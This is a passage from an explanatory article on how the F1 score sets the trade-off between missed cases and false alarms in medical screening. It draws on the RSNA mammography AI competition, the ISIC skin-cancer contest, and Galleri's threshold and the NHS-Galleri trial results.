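F-beta = (1 + β²)TP / (people flagged + β² × people with the disease)

As before, flagging one more person adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, (1 + β²)p to the numerator, so F-beta rises if p is more than F-beta / (1 + β²). The best threshold for F2 is therefore one fifth of the best F2, and the exchange rate is 5/F2 − 1 false alarms per extra case. That is 9 when the best F2 is 0.5 and 4.6 when it is 0.9, and it is never below 4 because F2 cannot exceed 1.

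F2 does lead to lower thresholds, and with either model in the example, the programme would call back people with a 20% risk. But the thresholds still differ between the models. The weaker model's best F2 is 0.39, which gives a threshold of 7.8% and an exchange rate of about 12. The stronger model's is 0.69, which gives 13.8% and about 6. The programme would now call back a person with a 10% risk only if it used the weaker model.

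F2 also fails to select C in the earlier example, with scores of 0.43 for A, 0.59 for B and 0.45 for C. C would suit a programme that accepted 20 false alarms per extra case, but F-beta favours C over B only when β is above about 2.9.

For a calibrated model, setting the threshold directly is simpler than searching for the value of β that gives the desired exchange rate. A programme that accepts 20 false alarms per extra case should flag everyone whose risk is at least 1 in 21. To choose β instead, developers would need to know the model's best score first, and the same β would give a different rate for the next model.

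### Weights that depend on the classifier

Hand and Christen, in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, reached a similar criticism from a different argument. They showed that F1 is also a weighted arithmetic mean of recall and precision. The weight on recall is the number of people with the disease divided by the sum of that number and the number of people flagged, and precision gets the rest. Classifiers flag different numbers of people, so the weights differ between classifiers.

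F1 gives recall a weight of 63% for classifier A, 48% for B and 14% for C, so C's high recall contributes little to its F1 score. Hand and Christen argue that the relative importance of precision and recall should depend on the problem and the user's aims. They liken comparing classifiers with different weights to comparing one person's height in centimetres with another's in inches.

This argument is weakened by its dependence on rewriting F1 as an ordinary average. When F1 is written as a harmonic mean, its formula is the same for every classifier. The half-F1 threshold is a stronger objection because it determines which people the programme would call back, however the formula is written.

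Hand and Christen suggest comparing classifiers at thresholds where they all flag the same number of people. F1 then uses the same weights for every classifier, but precision alone would give the same ranking. They also suggest setting the threshold to flag as many items as there are true matches. That may suit their own subject, finding records that refer to the same person, but it would be very restrictive in screening. The English breast programme sends about four women for further checks for each cancer it finds.

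*What the F-measure doesn't measure* (Powers, 2015) lists seven flaws in the measure, some of which have no effect on the choice of a screening classifier. For example, Powers objects that 1 − F1 is not a true mathematical distance, while 1 − F-star is. F1 and F-star rank classifiers identically on any one set of people, so this flaw cannot change which classifier a programme selects.

The objection to averaging matters more. Suppose one classifier has an F1 of 0.9 at one hospital and 0.1 at another, while a second has 0.52 at both. The second has the higher average F1, but the first has the higher average F-star, 0.44 against 0.35. Both measures rank the classifiers the same way at each hospital, but their averages rank them in opposite orders, so average F1 is a poor basis for choosing between classifiers tested at several sites.

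In Powers's main example, the word "water" is a noun about 90% of the time. A language program that always labels it a noun, without analysing the sentence, has 100% recall and 90% precision, giving an F1 of 0.95. Powers found that developers were raising F1 by making their systems guess in this way. Such guessing raises F1 only when the class of interest is common. Few people in a screened population have the condition, so flagging everyone gives a very low F1.

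Flagging everyone earns a higher F1 when the test set is enriched with positive cases. Christen and colleagues show that it gives an F1 of 0.51 on the Wisconsin Breast Cancer data set, where about a third of the 699 records are positive. A classifier with an F1 of 0.55 on those data would be barely better than flagging everyone, while the same F1 at 1% prevalence would be a large improvement.

### Proper and improper measures

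A performance measure is proper if, on average, no model can score better than one that gives everyone their correct probability of disease. With an improper measure, a model that gives incorrect probabilities can score better. Van Calster and colleagues tested 32 measures for this property and for a clear purpose, either describing a model's statistical performance or judging its decisions using the consequences of each kind of error. In the published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), 17 measures passed both tests, 14 passed one, and only F1 failed both.

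Van Calster and colleagues simulated 2,000 data sets of 1,000 people each, with a prevalence of about 30%. They compared a model that gave the correct probabilities with ten distorted versions, all at a 10% threshold. Five of the distorted models had a higher average F1 than the correct one, but none had a higher net benefit, a measure that weights false alarms against detected cases at a stated exchange rate.

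One of the five models understated everyone's risk, yet its F1 was 0.559, compared with 0.500 for the correct model. When this model gave a risk of 10%, the true risk was about 23%, so it flagged fewer people. The best F1 in the simulation was about 0.56, so by the half-F1 rule the best threshold for F1 was about 28%. Understating the risks raised F1 because it moved the real threshold closer to 28%, even though the chosen threshold of 10% meant accepting nine false alarms to find one more case.

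The same thing happened with real patients. ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, had underestimated their risk. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected its probabilities and kept the threshold at 10%, F1 fell from 0.818 to 0.756 and accuracy from 79% to 69%. Net benefit hardly changed, from 0.443 to 0.444.

The corrected model found about 13 more malignant tumours and wrongly flagged about 105 more benign ones, or about eight false alarms for each extra malignant tumour found. That is just within the nine that a 10% threshold allows. An F1 of 0.818 allows only 1.4, so F1 fell sharply. Someone selecting by F1 would have kept the uncorrected model, whose probabilities were wrong.

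By the half-F1 rule, F1 passes the first test, meaning the correct model is sure to have the highest F1, only if the threshold is half the best F1. Van Calster and colleagues say that it passes when the threshold equals the prevalence, which is not true in general. In their simulation, half the best F1 was 28% and the prevalence was 30%, too close to tell the two explanations apart. At a prevalence of 1% and a best F1 of 0.57, the threshold would be 1% by their account and 28.5% by the half-F1 rule.

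Accuracy, precision and recall also fail the first test, because they are improper at most thresholds that a clinician would choose. They pass the second test because each describes a single statistical fact, while F1 changes the balance between missed cases and false alarms without anyone having stated how much harm each does. Whether that makes F1 worse than accuracy is a matter of judgement, and Van Calster and colleagues advise against using either to select a classifier.

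The first test also matters less if developers set each model's threshold to maximize its F1. Understating everyone's risk does not change the order of the scores, so it would no longer improve a model's F1. The rate at which F1 trades missed cases against false alarms would still vary.

### When is F1 a suitable measure?

F1 is more useful where true negatives have no clear meaning. When software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, its true marks, false marks and missed cancers can be counted, but there is no natural way to count the healthy spots it left unmarked. Accuracy and specificity can't be calculated without that count, but precision, recall and F1 can. Van Calster and colleagues explicitly exclude such tasks from their criticism. But once a programme uses the marks to decide which women to call back, each woman has a positive or negative result, so true negatives are easy to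 count.

F1 ignores true negatives, but this common objection matters less than it seems when the classifiers are tested on the same people. The number of healthy people is then fixed, so the number of false alarms determines the number of true negatives. Net benefit also leaves out true negatives, but it differs from F1 in that the user states the exchange rate between missed cases and false alarms in advance.

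In *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure* (2024), Hand, Christen and Ziyad defend F1 and similar measures against Powers. They argue that features such as ignoring true negatives are "properties" rather than "shortcomings", and that a measure is good or bad only for a particular purpose. Their table of measures lists F-beta as one that takes costs into account, which is only partly true. β sets the lowest possible exchange rate between missed cases and false alarms, but the model's performance determines how far the actual rate is above that minimum.

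Hand and colleagues recommend matching the measure to the purpose, which tends to count against F1 in screening. Christen and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the defence, consider F1 suitable only when the negative class is of no interest. They give cancer testing as an example where the negative class does matter, because people without cancer care a great deal about being correctly cleared.

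F1 is still often a better choice than accuracy for a rare disease. Selecting by accuracy means accepting at most one false alarm per extra case found, whereas selecting by F1 sets a higher limit for any imperfect model. That limit may even be close to the one the programme wants. If a programme accepts up to nine false alarms per extra case and its model's best F1 is 0.2, choosing the threshold by F1 gives the right answer, a risk of 10%. But if a new model raises the best F1 to 0.6, the threshold rises to 30%, and the programme stops calling back people whose risk is between 10% and 30%.

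## What did selecting by F1 produce in a mammography competition?

Selecting by F1 produced a winner that found just under half the cancers in the test set, although nearly two thirds of the breasts it flagged had cancer. A combination of the ten best entries found 68% of the cancers, but its F1 was lower than the winner's because it gave more false alarms.

### The competition and its data

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) ran the competition from November 2022 to February 2023 on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. Entrants had to build software that could read screening mammograms without a radiologist. According to RSNA, 2,146 people took part, and the eight highest-scoring teams shared $50,000.

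The mammograms came from Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and BreastScreen Victoria in Australia. Trivedi, Vazirabad and colleagues explain in *Open-Source Dataset for the RSNA Screening Mammography Cancer Detection Challenge* that the organisers selected 10,000 women from each site, 400 of them with cancer, so cancer was about five times as common as in ordinary screening. After the organisers removed faulty records, 19,418 examinations remained, one for each woman. Entrants could train on 11,913 of these, a public leaderboard used another 2,090, and the final ranking used the other 5,415, which the organisers kept private.

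Entrants gave a separate answer for each breast. Cancer usually affects only one, so about 2% of the 10,830 breasts in the final test had it.

The organisers included only cancers that radiologists had found at screening and left out interval cancers. This makes the software's recall look better than it would in a real programme, where some cancers are hard for anyone to see. But the healthy women were harder to classify than usual. Across the whole data set, radiologists had called back 27% of the women who turned out not to have cancer, far more than in a normal programme.

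### Why probabilistic F1 favours yes-or-no answers

RSNA ranked the entries by probabilistic F1, which is calculated directly from a model's scores. Yacouby and Axman (2020) proposed it in *Probabilistic Extension of Precision, Recall, and F1 Score for More Thorough Evaluation* for language software such as Amazon's Alexa, where they worked. A voice assistant may act on its second guess if the first makes no sense, so they wanted a measure that included the model's confidence in each guess.

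Their measure replaces counts with sums of scores. If a breast with cancer has a score of 0.7, it counts as 0.7 of a true positive, and a healthy breast with the same score counts as 0.7 of a false alarm. Precision is then the summed scores of the breasts with cancer divided by the sum of all scores. Recall is the same numerator divided by the number of breasts with cancer. Their harmonic mean is

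probabilistic F1 = 2 × summed scores of the breasts with cancer / (sum of all scores + number of breasts with cancer)

If every score is 0 or 1, this is ordinary F1.

The measure is meant to use the model's confidence, but entrants can usually score higher by hiding it. Take one breast whose probability of cancer is p, and call its score s. Let T be the summed scores of all the other breasts with cancer, and D the sum of all the other scores plus the number of cancers. The expected result is then approximately

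(2T + 2ps) / (D + s)

This is a weighted average of 2T/D, the result when s is 0, and 2p, whose weight grows with s. Raising s therefore increases the result if 2p is larger than 2T/D and lowers it if 2p is smaller, so the best score is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The best score changes from 0 to 1 where p is half the current F1, as it does for ordinary F1.

The winning entry shows that the effect can be large. Chen, Partridge and colleagues (2025) evaluated 1,537 of the 1,687 submitted algorithms in *Performance of Algorithms Submitted in the 2023 RSNA Screening Mammography Breast Cancer*. Their percentages imply that the final test included 214 breasts with cancer and the winner flagged 161 breasts, 104 of which had cancer. Ordinary F1 on those counts is 0.555, which matches the winner's official score, so the winner almost certainly gave yes-or-no answers.

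About 65% of the flagged breasts had cancer, as did about 1% of the other 10,669. If the winner had used each group's cancer rate as its score, the scores would have been calibrated and would have separated the same two groups, but the entry's probabilistic F1 would have dropped by 0.23 to 0.32.

If the winner had kept a score of 1 for the flagged breasts and given 0.01 to all the others, even those small scores would have added 107 to the denominator and lowered the result to 0.44.

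Most entrants avoided this penalty. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Top AI models show high accuracy in breast cancer screening* (2025) reports that 1,072 of the 1,537 algorithms (70%) gave yes-or-no answers and the other 465 gave probabilities. Some teams may have submitted yes-or-no answers out of habit, but anyone who tried both on the public leaderboard would probably have seen the difference in score.

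Yacouby and Axman say that their measure, probabilistic F1, does not test calibration, and they advise using it alongside a measure that does. RSNA ranked entries by probabilistic F1 alone. A health service that had only a model's yes-or-no answers could not raise recall by lowering the threshold. It would have to run the model again to recover the scores, which is possible for the many entries whose code is public.

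The measure is also easy to misread. Chakraborty (2023), in *Screening Mammography Breast Cancer Detection*, trained several models on the competition's images and interpreted a probabilistic F1 of about 0.5 as no better than chance. An AUROC of 0.5 would mean that, but flagging every breast in the competition's final test would have given an F1 of 0.04.

### How many cancers did the entries find?

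The 1,537 algorithms had a median recall of 27.6%, a median precision of 36.9% and a median call-back rate of 1.7%. These medians may come from different algorithms. An algorithm with the median recall would have found about 59 of the 214 cancers.

Chen and colleagues also combined the best entries, flagging a breast if any algorithm in the group did. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

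| Entry | Cancers found | False alarms | Recall | Precision | Call-back rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 104 | 57 | 48.6% | 64.6% | 1.5% | 0.555 |
| Top three combined | 130 | 134 | 60.7% | 49.2% | 2.4% | 0.544 |
| Top ten combined | 145 | 238 | 67.8% | 37.9% | 3.5% | 0.486 |

The top ten together found 41 more cancers than the winner and gave 181 more false alarms, or 4.4 for each extra cancer. Finding more cancers would raise the winner's F1 of 0.555 only if there were fewer than 2.6 false alarms per extra cancer, so the combination scores lower. The top three together gave 3.0, just over that limit. Their F1 is so close to the winner's that a different sample of women could easily have reversed the order.

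Cancer is about five times rarer in ordinary screening than in this data set. If recall and specificity stayed the same there, the combination would give about 22 extra false alarms for each extra cancer it found compared with the winner, rather than four or five. The winner's precision would fall from 65% to about 27%, and the combination's from 38% to about 11%. Trivedi and colleagues warn that precision from this data set means little without such a correction.

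The figure of 22 is probably too high, because the test set included so many healthy women whose mammograms had already looked suspicious to a radiologist. Even so, a programme that accepts only 10 false alarms per extra cancer might reasonably prefer the winner, while one that accepts 30 should prefer the combination. Selecting by F1 would give the second programme the wrong classifier.

The combination may have had higher recall because its algorithms recognised different cancers, or simply because it flagged more than twice as many breasts. Chen said in a press release (RSNA, 2025) that the algorithms were surprisingly complementary, and that their thresholds were "optimized for positive predictive value and high specificity". A lower threshold on the winning model might have found many of the same extra cancers. Comparing the combination with the winning model at the same call-back rate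 would show how much the other nine models added.

All ten missed the same 69 cancers, including a 6-millimetre invasive tumour in a 69-year-old woman. They also all flagged a breast in a 58-year-old woman whose biopsy was benign.

### How do radiologists compare?

American radiologists find far more of the cancers than the winner did, but give many more false alarms. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020) gives these radiologists' average recall as 86.9%. The radiologists call back 9% to 10% of women, and only 4% to 5% of those called back have cancer. In the study's Swedish data, recall was 77.1% for a single radiologist and 83.9% for a consensus of radiologists.

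These call-back rates are shares of women, while the competition's are shares of breasts. The winner flagged 1.5% of breasts, or up to 3% of women. The top ten together flagged 3.5% of breasts, or up to 7% of women. At the normal prevalence of cancer, these figures would fall to about 1.5% and 5% of women.

By a rough calculation, an average American radiologist might have scored an F1 of about 0.42 in the competition, well below the winner's 0.555, despite finding 82 more cancers. With 86.9% recall, the radiologist would find 186 of the 214 cancers. If each false alarm in ordinary practice concerns one breast, about 4.5% of healthy breasts are wrongly flagged, which would mean about 480 false alarms in the test set. The real score would probably be lower, because the healthy women in the test set were harder to clear than those in ordinary practice.

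There were about five extra false alarms for each extra cancer found in the test set, which corresponds to about 26 in ordinary screening. American programmes already accept an average of roughly 21 false alarms for each cancer, so a higher F1 would probably not be enough reason for them to replace their radiologists with the winning model.

European programmes call back fewer women, and a similar calculation for the AI-supported radiologists in the MASAI trial gives an F1 of about 0.74. These radiologists found about 80% of the cancers and would have easily beaten the winner. A classifier with high recall can therefore win on F1, but only if it separates cancers from healthy breasts much better than the competition's entries did.

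According to RSNA's press release, the top-ten combination performed close to the level of an average screening radiologist in Europe or Australia. That seems generous on recall. The combination found 67.8% of cancers that radiologists had already detected, while the Swedish radiologists' recall of 77.1% also accounts for cancers they missed that were diagnosed within a year of the screen. The combination's recall would probably have been lower if the competition had included such cancers.

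Recall varies so much between studies that one could find a benchmark to suit almost any claim. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, which covers 45,602 examinations at two centres, human readers had a recall of 48.0%, almost the same as the winner's, and a precision of about 17%. A recall that low in a working programme probably means that the study counted many later cancers as missed. In *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, radiologists called back 22.5% of women and reached a recall of 69.9%, with a precision of only 0.5%.

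### What else kept recall low?

Entrants had about three months to build their models and a limited set of training images. Chakraborty counted 1,158 images with cancer among the roughly 54,700 that RSNA released. Teams could add other public images, but commercial developers can often train on much larger private collections. The models also had to be small enough to run on Kaggle's servers. Chen, interviewed by Allegretto in *Algorithms from RSNA's AI mammography challenge perform well*, took the results as evidence that strong models are possible even with open data and little computing power.

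The top three algorithms together had a recall of 68.1% on the Australian data but only 52.0% on the American data. The ranking rule was the same for both, so it cannot explain this gap by itself. The women, equipment and screening practices differed between the two sites, and the algorithms had lower recall on images from Hologic machines, which produced most of the American images.

*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* describes another algorithm whose performance depended on the equipment. It did nearly as well as two radiologists on images from Siemens and GE machines but considerably worse on those from Philips machines. Giving each type of machine its own threshold did not close the gap, so the developers' choice of threshold did not fully explain it.

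The winning model also found a higher proportion of invasive cancers (56.7%) than of non-invasive ones (29.7%), which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. About three in ten cancers in the test set were non-invasive, so the same model would have had a higher recall on a set with a smaller proportion of them.

An earlier competition suggests that a different ranking rule would not have been enough to produce a good replacement for radiologists. Schaffter and colleagues describe the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge of 2016–17, which ranked its entries by AUROC and by the area under part of the same curve. On the American data, the organisers set each algorithm's threshold to match the local radiologists' recall of 85.9%. The best entry had a specificity of 68.5%, so it would have called back nearly a third of healthy women. On the Swedish data, the same method reached 81.2% specificity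 at a recall of 83.9%.

Models improved between the two competitions, so the later entries might have given fewer false alarms at that recall. But nobody can tell from the yes-or-no answers that most RSNA entrants submitted.

### What would a minimum recall have changed?

A competition can rule out low-recall solutions by scoring models only on their performance above a chosen level of recall. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) did this in its 2024 contest to find skin cancers in whole-body photographs. The organisers ranked 2,739 teams by the part of the area under the ROC curve that lies above 80% recall. According to *Automated triage of cancer-suspicious skin lesions with 3D total-body photography* (Kurtansky, Gillis and colleagues, 2025), they wanted to focus on the low rates of missed cancer that clinics need.

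The ROC curve plots recall against the share of healthy cases flagged at each threshold. The area under the curve and above 80% recall equals 0.2 times the model's average specificity at recalls between 80% and 100%. A perfect model scores 0.2, and one that guesses at random scores 0.02. The ISIC winner scored 0.1726, so its average specificity over that range was about 86%. Results below 80% recall don't count towards the score, so finding half the cancers with almost no false alarms would not raise it.

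This rule would have reversed the order of the RSNA winner and the top-ten combination. If their yes-or-no answers were scored with ties broken at random, the winner would get about 0.04 and the combination about 0.06. Both scores are poor because neither set of answers reaches 80% recall without flagging many more breasts at random. Entrants would have had a strong reason to submit detailed scores instead of yes-or-no answers.

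The ISIC test set had 342 cancers among 370,704 skin lesions, or about one in 1,100. To find 80% of the cancers, the winning model had to flag about 50 lesions for each cancer it found, and to find 90% it had to flag about 98. Its F1 at 80% recall was about 0.04. A team trying to maximise F1 would have set a much higher threshold and missed more cancers.

Setting a minimum recall does not determine which model is best for a particular clinic. The best ISIC entry at 80% recall flagged about 42 lesions per cancer, fewer than the winner did, and the best at 90% recall flagged about 89. The winner had the best average over the whole range, but a clinic that had chosen 80% recall would have done better with another entry.

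The ranking was also sensitive to chance. The five prizewinners' scores differed by less than 0.001, and three of them ranked more than 700 places higher than they had on the public leaderboard. The RSNA competition's final test had even fewer cancers, so changing the metric would not have removed this problem there.

Other breast screening competitions have used radiologists' performance as a reference point or published several measures. Grand Challenge's *Performance Evaluation* describes a contest that added AUROC to the specificity at the operating point of an average British breast radiologist. The *Evaluation* page of PRISM-AI, a competition to predict breast cancer risk over five years, ranks models by a form of AUROC unless the reader chooses calibration. It is also meant to show each model's net benefit at risk thresholds from 0% to 5%, so a programme that already knows how many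 false positives it will accept per cancer found can compare the models at the matching threshold.

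## What is gained and lost when precision comes first?

Putting precision first spares healthy people unnecessary tests and saves specialists' time, but the programme misses more cases. In cancer screening these tend to be early cancers, which screening is meant to find. For example, in a trial of 142,250 people in England, about half of the positive results from Galleri, a blood test for many kinds of cancer, were correct. But the test missed more than two thirds of the cancers that doctors diagnosed within a year of a test, and the trial found no fall in late-stage cancer.

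A test can achieve high precision by flagging almost nobody, so developers usually fix a very low false-alarm rate and then maximize recall at that rate.

### When are false alarms most costly?

The case for precision is strongest when the follow-up test is dangerous, as with ovarian cancer, which usually takes an operation to confirm. *DNA methylation biomarkers for early detection of ovarian cancer* cites modelling in which a screening test for women at average risk needs a specificity of about 99.6% and a recall of at least 75% to reach an acceptable precision. If one woman in 2,000 has the disease, those figures give a precision of about 9%, or 11 false alarms for each cancer found. With the same recall but 98% specificity, there would be 53 false alarms for each cancer found.

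False alarms also add up when people take a test every year. At 95% specificity, a healthy person has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten years, compared with 4% at 99.55% specificity. These figures assume that each year's result is independent of the others, and they are too high if the same people keep getting false alarms. The same arithmetic applies to someone who takes ten tests for ten different cancers in one year. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) gives this buildup of false alarms as one reason for using a single test for many cancers.

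A shortage of specialists is another reason to put precision first. Among a million healthy people, a test with 99.55% specificity gives 4,500 false alarms and one with 95% specificity gives 50,000. If clinics cannot see the extra 45,500 people, a lower threshold just makes everyone wait longer, including those with cancer. Neal and colleagues note that only about 6% of urgent referrals for suspected cancer in England lead to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 52% of positive Galleri results. An appointment is therefore much more likely to find cancer in someone with a positive Galleri result, but the patients referred urgently have symptoms that need explaining, so they lose something if they have to wait. Ground News' *NHS trial of blood test offers 'genuine hope'* (2026) mentions concern that Galleri referrals would make it harder for the health service to meet its target for prompt diagnosis.

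Finally, some missed cases do little harm. If a disease is just as treatable once symptoms appear, or would never have caused symptoms, finding it early justifies few false alarms. Many prostate cancers are like this, and prostate cancers made up a third of the cancers that Galleri missed in the English trial.

### How did GRAIL set Galleri's threshold?

Tumours release DNA fragments into the blood. These fragments carry chemical tags, called methylation, in patterns that differ from those of healthy tissue. *Analytical validation of a multi-cancer early detection test with cancer signal origin* (Alexander, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a machine-learning classifier that reads these patterns at more than 100,000 places in the genome. If the classifier finds a cancer signal, it also predicts which organ the signal comes from, so doctors know where to look first.

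A developer can set the false-alarm rate of such a test by scoring blood samples from people without cancer and placing the threshold above nearly all of their scores. *TOTEM* describes a different test, with its threshold at the 98th percentile of scores from healthy people in the training data.

GRAIL developed its Galleri test from CCGA, a study of about 15,000 people with and without cancer. False alarms influenced the design from the start. According to *Circulating Tumor DNA in Ovarian Cancer*, the first part of the study compared several ways of analysing the DNA at a specificity of 98%, and methylation performed best. *Transforming the landscape of early cancer detection using blood tests* explains that the developers then designed the test for high specificity because they intended it for whole populations. An early version reached a specificity of 99.3% in validation, and a later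 one 99.5%. In its *Galleri Fact Sheet* (2025), GRAIL advertises a false-alarm rate of 0.4% as the lowest of any available test of this kind.

At 99.5% specificity, recall in the final CCGA validation depended heavily on cancer stage. Stage I cancers are small and have not spread, while stage IV cancers have spread to distant parts of the body.

| Stage | Recall | Missed per 100 cancers |
|---|---|---|
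| I | 16.8% | 83 |
| II | 40.4% | 60 |
| III | 77.0% | 23 |
| IV | 90.1% | 10 |
| All | 51.5% | 49 |

*Early detection of multiple cancers* attributes the low figure for stage I to early tumours releasing little DNA. Advanced cancers get the highest scores, so a high threshold detects most of them but misses most of the early ones.

Even these figures are probably higher than screening would achieve, because the people with cancer in CCGA already had a diagnosis when they gave blood. *Performance and safety of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Nabavizadeh, McDonnell and colleagues, 2026) reports on PATHFINDER 2, a study of adults aged 50 or over in the United States and Canada who had no suspected cancer. Among the 32,007 people who could be analysed, Galleri flagged 287, of whom 173 had cancer, giving a precision of 60.3%. It missed another 267 cancers diagnosed within a year, so its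 recall was 39.3%.

Follow-up after a false alarm was often fairly light. Before any whole-body scan, 46% of the people with false alarms had an invasive procedure, compared with 89% of those with cancer. Four people without cancer had surgery, and all four had benign growths. Because false alarms were rare, only 0.6% of everyone tested had an invasive procedure after a positive result.

### What did the NHS-Galleri trial find?

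The trial recruited people aged 50 to 77 in eight regions of England. Everyone gave blood at the start, and about nine in ten came back for each of two further yearly visits. The researchers assigned 71,122 people at random to have their blood tested and 71,128 to have it stored. Trial nurses contacted people with a positive result and referred them to National Health Service (NHS) clinics. Both groups could still attend the usual breast, bowel and cervical screening.

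Neal and colleagues counted a positive result as correct if doctors diagnosed a new cancer within about 12 months. They counted a cancer as missed if doctors diagnosed it within the same period after a negative result.

| Round | Tests | Cancers found | False alarms | Missed cases | Specificity | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70,325 | 419 | 303 | 708 | 99.56% | 58.0% | 37.2% |
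| Second | 64,498 | 261 | 257 | 702 | 99.60% | 50.4% | 27.1% |
| Third | 62,323 | 257 | 304 | 704 | 99.50% | 45.8% | 26.7% |
| All | 197,146 | 937 | 864 | 2,114 | 99.55% | 52.0% | 30.7% |

Precision fell after the first round mainly because recall fell. The share of people diagnosed with cancer within the year fell only from 1.6% to 1.5%, but the first test had already found many of the cancers with a strong signal. By the third round, precision was below one half, so flagging nobody would have been more accurate. Over all three rounds, Galleri gave only 73 more correct labels than flagging nobody.

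The true precision may be somewhat higher, because some of the false alarms were probably real cancers that doctors could not yet find. Of the 303 people with false alarms in the first round, 54 were diagnosed with cancer in the next two rounds, compared with about nine expected at the trial's average rate. In 44 of them, the cancer was in a place the test had predicted.

Neal and colleagues do not calculate recall by stage, because a cancer can advance between the test and the diagnosis, but their counts allow a rough comparison. Galleri had flagged 366 of the 1,779 cancers that doctors diagnosed at stage I or II (21%), and 45% of the rest. Nearly half of the cancers it missed were prostate or breast cancers. For 12 types that cause most cancer deaths, including lung, bowel and pancreatic cancer, recall was 63% in the first round and about 50% in the next two. GRAIL's fact sheet gives a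 figure of 76.3% from the CCGA study for the same 12 types.

The trial's main question was whether yearly testing would reduce the number of people diagnosed at stage III or IV with one of those 12 types. Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis*, compared the two groups after three rounds and at least a year of further follow-up. They had projected a fall of about 20% when planning the trial.

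| Diagnoses of the 12 types | Blood tested | Blood stored | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage III or IV (primary endpoint) | 706 | 688 | 1.03 (0.92 to 1.14) |
| Stage IV | 342 | 397 | 0.86 (0.74 to 1.00) |
| Stage III | 360 | 287 | about 1.25 |
| Stage I or II | 647 | 559 | 1.16 (1.03 to 1.30) |

(The rows do not add up exactly because the counting rules differed slightly.)

The trial missed its primary endpoint, and the interval rules out anything close to a 20% fall over this period. The group whose blood was tested had 55 fewer stage IV diagnoses but 73 more at stage III. Emergency diagnoses, which tend to have a worse outlook, fell by 21% across all cancers, from 286 to 225.

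The stage IV result is tentative because it was not formally tested. The statistical plan allowed formal tests of further outcomes only if the trial met its primary endpoint, which it did not. Sasieni and colleagues write that the results "suggest the possibility" of fewer stage IV cancers in the second and third rounds.

### How did investigators and critics respond?

GRAIL, which funded the trial, has described the results less cautiously than the paper does. GRAIL's *Galleri Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the test "clinically proven" to reduce stage IV diagnoses. Bob Ragusa, then GRAIL's chief executive, said in a press release quoted by the trade magazine CLP that the trial was the strongest evidence so far that such tests can shift the stage at which cancers are found.

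Charles Swanton, one of the two chief investigators, acknowledged on the NHS-Galleri website that the trial did not meet its primary goal. He pointed to a fall of more than 20% in stage IV cancers in the second and third rounds, which he considers clinically meaningful because the outlook at stage IV is much worse. Over the whole trial, the fall was 14%.

Richard Houlston of the Institute of Cancer Research in London said researchers had presented the findings "far more positively than the overall results justify", according to Ground News. An editorial published alongside the main results gave an unambiguous "no" on whether the test was ready for population-wide screening, as quoted in *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III* (Levin-Scherz, 2026).

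In September 2026, the day after two journals published papers on the trial, a panel of outside experts advised the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on whether to approve Galleri. GRAIL's *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026) reports that the panel voted 10–0 that the test is safe, 6–4 that it is effective, and 7–2, with one abstention, that its benefits outweigh its risks. One member, the surgeon Victor van Berkel, said, "Perhaps my yes is a hopeful rather than an accurate one." ABC News' *FDA panel endorses first-of-a-kind cancer blood test from Grail* (2026) reports that the panel objected to the term "early detection", saying that GRAIL had not shown the test to be effective for that. The term is in the test's intended use, as given in the FDA's *Molecular and Clinical Genetics Panel of the Medical Devices Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026). The FDA does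 not have to follow the panel's advice, and GRAIL expects approval in the first part of 2027, according to MedTech Dive.

The critics and the panel disagree less than it appears from the headlines. The American panel was considering a prescription test that people can already buy, whereas a health service deciding whether to invite millions of healthy people needs good evidence of benefit. On the evidence so far, the editorial's conclusion seems right for a national programme.

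### Did the high threshold cause the missed endpoint?

To reduce stage III and IV diagnoses, a test has to find cancers at stage I or II that would otherwise be diagnosed later. Galleri's recall is lowest at stages I and II. The group whose blood was tested had 88 more stage I and II diagnoses of the 12 cancer types than the other group. Even if all 88 people would otherwise have had a late-stage diagnosis during the trial, late-stage diagnoses would have fallen by only 13%. On these numbers, Galleri found too few early cancers to produce the projected 20% reduction, although chance could have raised or lowered the figure of 88.

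Sasieni and colleagues accept that the model they used for their projection predicted a larger and faster shift than the trial produced. Newer versions of the model allow for lower recall.

Low recall for early cancers could also have a biological cause, however. If a small tumour releases almost no DNA, the patient's score will look like a healthy person's, and a lower threshold will mostly add false alarms. A blood test for bowel cancer gives some idea of how many false alarms a lower threshold can add. In the training data reported in *Discovery and validation of methylation signatures in blood-based circulating tumor cell-free DNA*, a high threshold gave 94.6% specificity and 80.6% recall, and a low one gave 85.9% specificity and 89.9% recall. If one person in 200 had bowel cancer, the lower threshold would add about 186 false alarms for each extra case found.

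If GRAIL had lowered Galleri's threshold until specificity was 95%, the trial would have had about 8,800 more false alarms. The number of extra cancers found would depend on how many of the 2,114 missed cancers had scores just below the current threshold. If the test had found a fifth of them, there would have been 21 extra false alarms for each extra cancer, similar to the average in American breast screening. If it had found only one in 20, there would have been about 84. Each false alarm could mean a search through several organs, which is more than most women face after a mammogram. Applying lower thresholds to the scores of people already in the trial would show which figure is closer.

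Short follow-up could also explain part of the result. Screening brings diagnoses forward, so a stage III cancer that the test finds this year may not be diagnosed in the control group until next year or later. By the end of the counting period, the tested group had 3,637 cancers of all kinds and the control group had 3,400. If most of the difference is due to earlier diagnosis, the control group will catch up, and some of its additional cancers will be at stage III or IV. If the difference is due to overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have caused harm, the gap will remain. The investigators plan to repeat the main analysis with another 12 months of data.

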